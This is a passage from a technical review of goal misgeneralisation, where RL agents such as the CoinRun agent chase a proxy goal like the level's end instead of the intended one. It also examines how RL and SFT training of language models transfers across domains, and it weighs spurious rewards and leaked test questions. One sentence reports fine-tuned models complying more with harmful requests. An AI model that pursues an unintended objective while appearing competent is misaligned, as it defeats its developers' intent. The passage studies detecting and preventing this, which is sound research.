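*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

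They found similar behaviour in three other environments:

| Environment | Training | Test | Agent's behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

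One can detect goal misgeneralisation by scoring the same behaviour under rival rewards, such as one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A raw score can mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the standard agent achieved only about 8% of the possible improvement over the baseline. The same paper describes a remedy, an agent that keeps learning in the test levels without seeing rewards there. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

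Different rewards may also predict the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the explanation that it had learned to move right. A test like this can only distinguish between rewards the experimenter has thought of.

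A policy's behaviour in training can't show why it fails on a new task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. It proves that a training method may then produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong objective, if the method guarantees only that its agents are capable and optimal in training.

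More varied training can separate the objectives. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze with cheese, though, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese appeared over quite a large area.

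A readable policy can reveal a failure before any test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees. One policy learned to reach a goal in a grid where the goal and some lava never moved, and its tree showed that it had not learned to seek the goal in general. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck is a capability failure by Langosco and colleagues' definition.

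### Whether a policy has a goal

A neural network may have no well-defined goal, and "move right" may be only an observer's description. The CoinRun agent gives some support to this view. Its critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, but the part that chooses actions went straight through the wall when it could. The coin's presence made no clear difference to the critic's estimates.

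The value gap under the intended reward is well defined, whatever the policy may be pursuing. One can also compare how well rival rewards predict behaviour without assuming that the network stores any of them. Langosco and colleagues formalise this comparison by calculating the probability that a run came from an agent seeking one of a list of candidate rewards, rather than from an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid, the candidates were rewards for reaching each square. When a policy travelled efficiently to the wrong square, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was seeking a reward. The probability was 7% for a policy that got stuck after its starting point moved. These results depend on the list of candidates and how likely each is beforehand, which is hard to decide in realistic tasks. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical.

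*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests on a much larger scale whether agents' choices are consistent. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Some agents had one goal, and others had two goals in succession. They then ran each agent 100 times with each of 276 pairs of objects, for a total of over 8 million runs.

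For agents trained without distracting objects, a model fitted to their choices gave each object a score and predicted choices from the differences between scores. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, it should choose the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Nothing in training required this consistency, so it is evidence that these agents had stable preferences.

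Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, but Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line. The result from a single pair of objects is therefore weak evidence for a general rule.

Preferences from the first goal also persisted after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training adjusts these until the goal's value reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, all values start at zero, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, its value starts at 1, so training adds 0.5 to each feature, raising cross to 1.5 and black to 0.5. The agent now reaches black crosses reliably but still assigns red a higher value than black.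 Retraining can close the gap on one task but leave a preference that causes a gap on another.

A model of this kind, fitted only to agents with one training goal, predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the goals predicted them almost as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, and trained each agent only once.

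### Training where the gap is largest

Randomly chosen training levels may include too few that distinguish the intended goal from a rival goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose training on the levels where the policy has the highest regret, which is the gap between its return and the best achievable return.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and cheese is in the corner of a maze in 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average return may produce it. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the policy can lose as much as 1. Training to minimise the largest regret on any level, where regret is the return lost relative to an optimal policy, rules this policy out because its regret is 1 in some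 levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the policy can observe the whole level, and training comes within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average under any mixture of the levels.

Experiments tested the idea in three grid environments, varying the share of training levels that separate the two goals. Agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in two environments and 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every method that selected levels by regret worked at 1%. The best method, which also edits levels and uses the highest achievable return in each, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. When its edits could create levels that separate the goals, it could succeed even if the original training set had none.

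The highest achievable return on a level is usually unknown. It can be estimated by the best return the agent has ever obtained there, but if the agent has never done well on the level, its regret will seem low. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than random training in keys and chests, where agents seldom got a high return by chance in the levels that separate the goals. The approach also requires rewards that are correct in rare situations, which designers may not have considered when they wrote the reward function.

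## Language models trained on one kind of task and tested on others

Developers often train a language model on mathematics or code, where a program called a verifier can check the answers, and then use it for other work, such as answering science questions or shopping on the web. The model is a policy. Its state is the text it has received and written so far, and its action is the next response. The reward is usually 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. In tasks with several turns, the environment's reply becomes part of the next state.

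In GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several responses to each question, and the algorithm weights each response by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7 and each wrong one a weight of −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

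### Which parts of the theory apply

The bounds for reward and dynamics shifts compare what happens in two tasks when the same action is taken in the same state. A mathematics question and a programming question are different states, so these bounds do not apply. One can instead treat all questions as states of a single large task, in which the two domains differ only in their starting questions. Some policy is then optimal in both domains. But a policy that answers every mathematics question correctly can still score anything from 0% to 100% in programming, because the mathematics rewards do not depend on its programming answers. Its programming score depends on what the model learned before the mathematics training and how its network generalises.

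For a single response, the value gap is still the best achievable success rate minus the model's own. Most test questions have a correct answer, so the best rate is close to 100% and the gap is roughly the model's error rate. That error rate includes questions the model would fail even after training on the target domain, so a more informative estimate compares the model with a copy of the same starting model trained on that domain. The copy is seldom optimal, so this estimate tends to be too low.

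The value gap is different from the change in score relative to the starting model. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine, and tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1, but a copy trained on WebShop scored 86.5. Training on SearchQA therefore raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points but left a gap of at least 39.4 points, ignoring sampling error. Many studies report only the change from the starting model, so the gap is unknown.

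### The 2025 studies

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to use compass directions in training, but left and right in the test. RL and SFT started from the same model. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

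| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model that followed it could do well under both rules, and the losses after SFT were avoidable. Every hand in the card game had a solution, but even after RL the model failed at least 85% of the games. Every RL run without some SFT first failed, because the model rambled and the verifier found no answer to reward.

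Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of SFT's failure to training prompts that never change. A model that always sees the same rule can ignore it without doing worse in training. When they varied the prompts and included step-by-step reasoning in the training data, SFT matched or beat RL on their benchmarks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once with RL and once with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions.

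| Test | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

They also compared more than 20 published models using a transferability index, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. RL models generally had a higher index, but the index can be misleading. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without extended reasoning, improved much less in mathematics. Its index for other reasoning tests was 742%, against 80% for the RL model, even though the RL model scored higher on three of those four tests. A small gain in mathematics or a low starting score on another test, such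 as the 10.7 on ACPBench, inflates the index.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable problems in six domains. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science also rose after training on other domains. Scores in logic, questions about tables and predicting a program's output rose substantially only after training in the same domain. Models trained on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as the models trained on that domain alone, which suggests that the domains don't conflict.

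The gap can be large in logic. On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people and objects from a list of clues, the full Guru model with 7 billion parameters scored 39.4. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained from the same base model with a focus on mathematics, scored 1.0. Harder training problems can also hurt transfer. Training on harder mathematics raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered it on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, from 82.3 to 73.1.

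In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They compared 18 published RL models with their starting models. On average, the RL models were 2.9 points more accurate in the domains covered by their RL training and 3.2 points less accurate elsewhere. The changes elsewhere ranged from −28 to +24 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. They also trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on mathematics, code or knowledge-based questions. None improved significantly overall outside its own domain, although training on mathematics helped with code. However, when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, its accuracy elsewhere rose by 1.4 points.

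Different starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Huan et al. and Cheng et al. started from base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The small model in *Breaking Barriers* had already been trained on a strong reasoning model's solutions, so it had less to gain from learning how to work through a question and present an answer.

### More training and more data for SFT

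Two 2026 studies suggest that earlier comparisons trained SFT models too briefly or on too little data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the poor transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base for a single pass through about 20,000 mathematics solutions. When they continued for eight passes, scores on several other tests fell at first, then recovered and rose above the starting model's. They also compared three schedules with the same number of training steps, the third of which used more examples per step.

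| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 solutions, one pass | 92.9 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 solutions, eight passes | 94.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 solutions, eight passes | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The first and last schedules differ by only 2 points on MATH500 but by 16.5 points in science. A model can therefore seem almost fully trained on the source task while still transferring poorly to other tasks. Training on solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, also raised the programming score to 43.8 and the science score to 53.0. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits such as checking its work and backtracking. Weaker models gained less. Supervised fine-tuning on long solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

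Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) using the same amount of data. SFT had used one solution per mathematics question, whereas Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight responses to each question during RL. When SFT used as many responses as RL, about 138,000, it did about as well as RL on non-mathematical tests. Around 98,000 of these responses had wrong final answers, but adding them still helped. The best SFT model beat RL, but 90% of its training data came from the RL-trained model, and much of its success was therefore due to RL.

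### From one agent task to another

In agent tasks, a model acts over many steps, and a command that works in one environment may do nothing in another. Xi and colleagues trained a separate copy of their 7-billion-parameter model with RL in each of five environments, then tested every copy in all five. The environments were WebShop, SearchQA, TextCraft (a crafting game), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

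| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model did better than before training in 15 of the 20 transfers, but the average improvement was only 3.4 points, about 8% of the improvement from training on the target. On average, it scored 38 points below the model trained on the target. The worst result was the transfer from BabyAI to WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list, which seems to have misled it in WebShop.

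At least some of these gaps are avoidable. A model trained first on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft, about as well as models trained on each alone. Transfer was much better within an environment than between environments. Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 from training on hard tasks.

Liu, Guan and colleagues mostly found losses in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026). They first gave Llama-3.1-8B supervised training on three of their four environments, then used RL on one environment at a time. Performance fell in all 12 transfers to another environment. They also started from a version with only a little RL on WebShop. Further RL on WebShop cut this model's success in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%, whereas RL in ALFWorld raised it to 73.0%. Xi and colleagues' model lost only 2.4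 points in transfer from WebShop to ALFWorld. The two studies used different models and starting points, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their other skills when trained in environments with detailed observations and long plans, but they compared only four environments. To test the effect of observations, they added irrelevant text to the agent's training observations, a method similar to domain randomisation. With the added text, the agent trained on WebShop had a success rate of 17.8% in ALFWorld, up from 10.8% without it but still below the 25.8% before training.

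*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports larger gains for a different skill, predicting how an environment will respond to an agent. RL on predicting a computer terminal's responses raised the terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores also rose for two kinds of environment the model was not trained on, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 for search. The paper attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments work. However, they appeared within the first 10 training steps, so the model may partly have been learning what form its answers should take.

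### What the model knew before training

Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL in one domain can draw out skills in another if the model learned them in pretraining. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text, while logic puzzles are rarer. This fits their results, but they inferred how common each domain was from general knowledge of pretraining. Difficulty could instead explain the results, since even within mathematics and code, the harder tests gained less from training on other domains, and some of the logic and simulation tests had the lowest starting scores.

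One way to check for existing skills is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter starting model caught up with the full Guru model at k = 64, so it could already solve many of these problems occasionally. On zebra puzzles, the Guru models solved problems that their starting models did not, which suggests they had learned something new. These results depend on how much randomness the researchers allow when sampling responses.

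### Staying close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that RL preserves old skills because it finds solutions close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across several kinds of RL and SFT. SFT could beat RL when its training data was chosen to minimize this divergence. But the evidence came mostly from synthetic tasks. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52 across language models and datasets, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation.

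Staying close to the starting model can explain why a model keeps its old skills, but not why it improves at tasks it never trained on, since a model that didn't change at all wouldn't improve at anything. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, scores on other tests recovered as training continued, although the extra training probably took the model further from its starting point.

### Leaked test questions

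If the pretraining data contained the test questions, a higher score may come from recall instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes RL experiments with spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether the answer is right. These rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, but only correct rewards steadily improved its score on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo models.

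Leaks make it hard to interpret gains in mathematics by Qwen models trained on another domain. For example, some of the transfer that Cheng and colleagues measured on MATH500 could be recall. Leaks are less likely to explain the results of Chu and colleagues, who used a Llama model and dealt the cards at random.

### Answers in the wrong format

Some of the largest apparent gains in reasoning may come from learning to write answers in a form the scoring program can read. In Hou and colleagues' study, the starting model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%. RL on mathematics raised the score to 45.7%, while one version of SFT lowered it to 1.1%. Lack of knowledge alone would not normally push a score so far below chance, so the program probably couldn't find an answer in most responses. A model that knew 46%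 of the answers but gave only a fifth of them in a readable form would score 9.2%, the same as the starting model.

This could account for much of the measured transfer. RL raised the average over Hou and colleagues' twelve non-mathematical tests by 10 points, and MMLU-Pro alone contributed 3 of them. BBH, which started at only 10.9, contributed another 2.7. On C-Eval and GroundCocoa, where the model started at 40.1 and 34.7, RL added only 3.5 and 0.1 points. *Breaking Barriers* reports a similarly suspicious score of 1.3% for a model trained on finance and tested on PubMedQA, a medical test on which the only possible answers are yes, no and maybe.

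Other experiments have tested the effect of format directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding any readable answer, right or wrong, raised scores significantly, but less than rewarding correct answers did. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Heckel, who used further RL to adapt every model, including the starting model, to the test's format. The models that had already been trained with RL then lost most of their advantage over the starting model. However, the extra training also adapted the models to the kind of question, so it could have removed real differences in skill.

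### Controls that would separate the explanations

A study of transfer needs scores on the target domain from the starting model, the transferred model and a copy of the starting model trained on that domain with the same budget. Further controls can help rule out other explanations for a gain.

| Other explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Reward the starting model for readable answers only, and accept correct answers in any format | The transferred model still scores higher |
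| Leaked questions | Use newly generated questions, several model families and a copy trained with random rewards | The gain appears on new questions, and random rewards do not produce it |
| Skills from pretraining | Take many responses per question from both models | The transferred model solves questions that the starting model never solves |
| Smaller changes to the model | Compare RL and SFT models with equal KL divergence from the starting model | One method still transfers better |

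The kind of reward can also affect the result. Mathematics training normally uses a verifier, while chat training uses a learned reward model, so a comparison between them changes both the questions and the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies the domain and the type of reward independently, while keeping the optimiser and the number of training questions fixed.

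The controlled experiments described here used models with at most 35 billion parameters, and researchers disagree about whether larger models transfer better. Ren and colleagues found broader transfer in stronger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that increasing a model's size raised its gains in the training domain more than its gains elsewhere.
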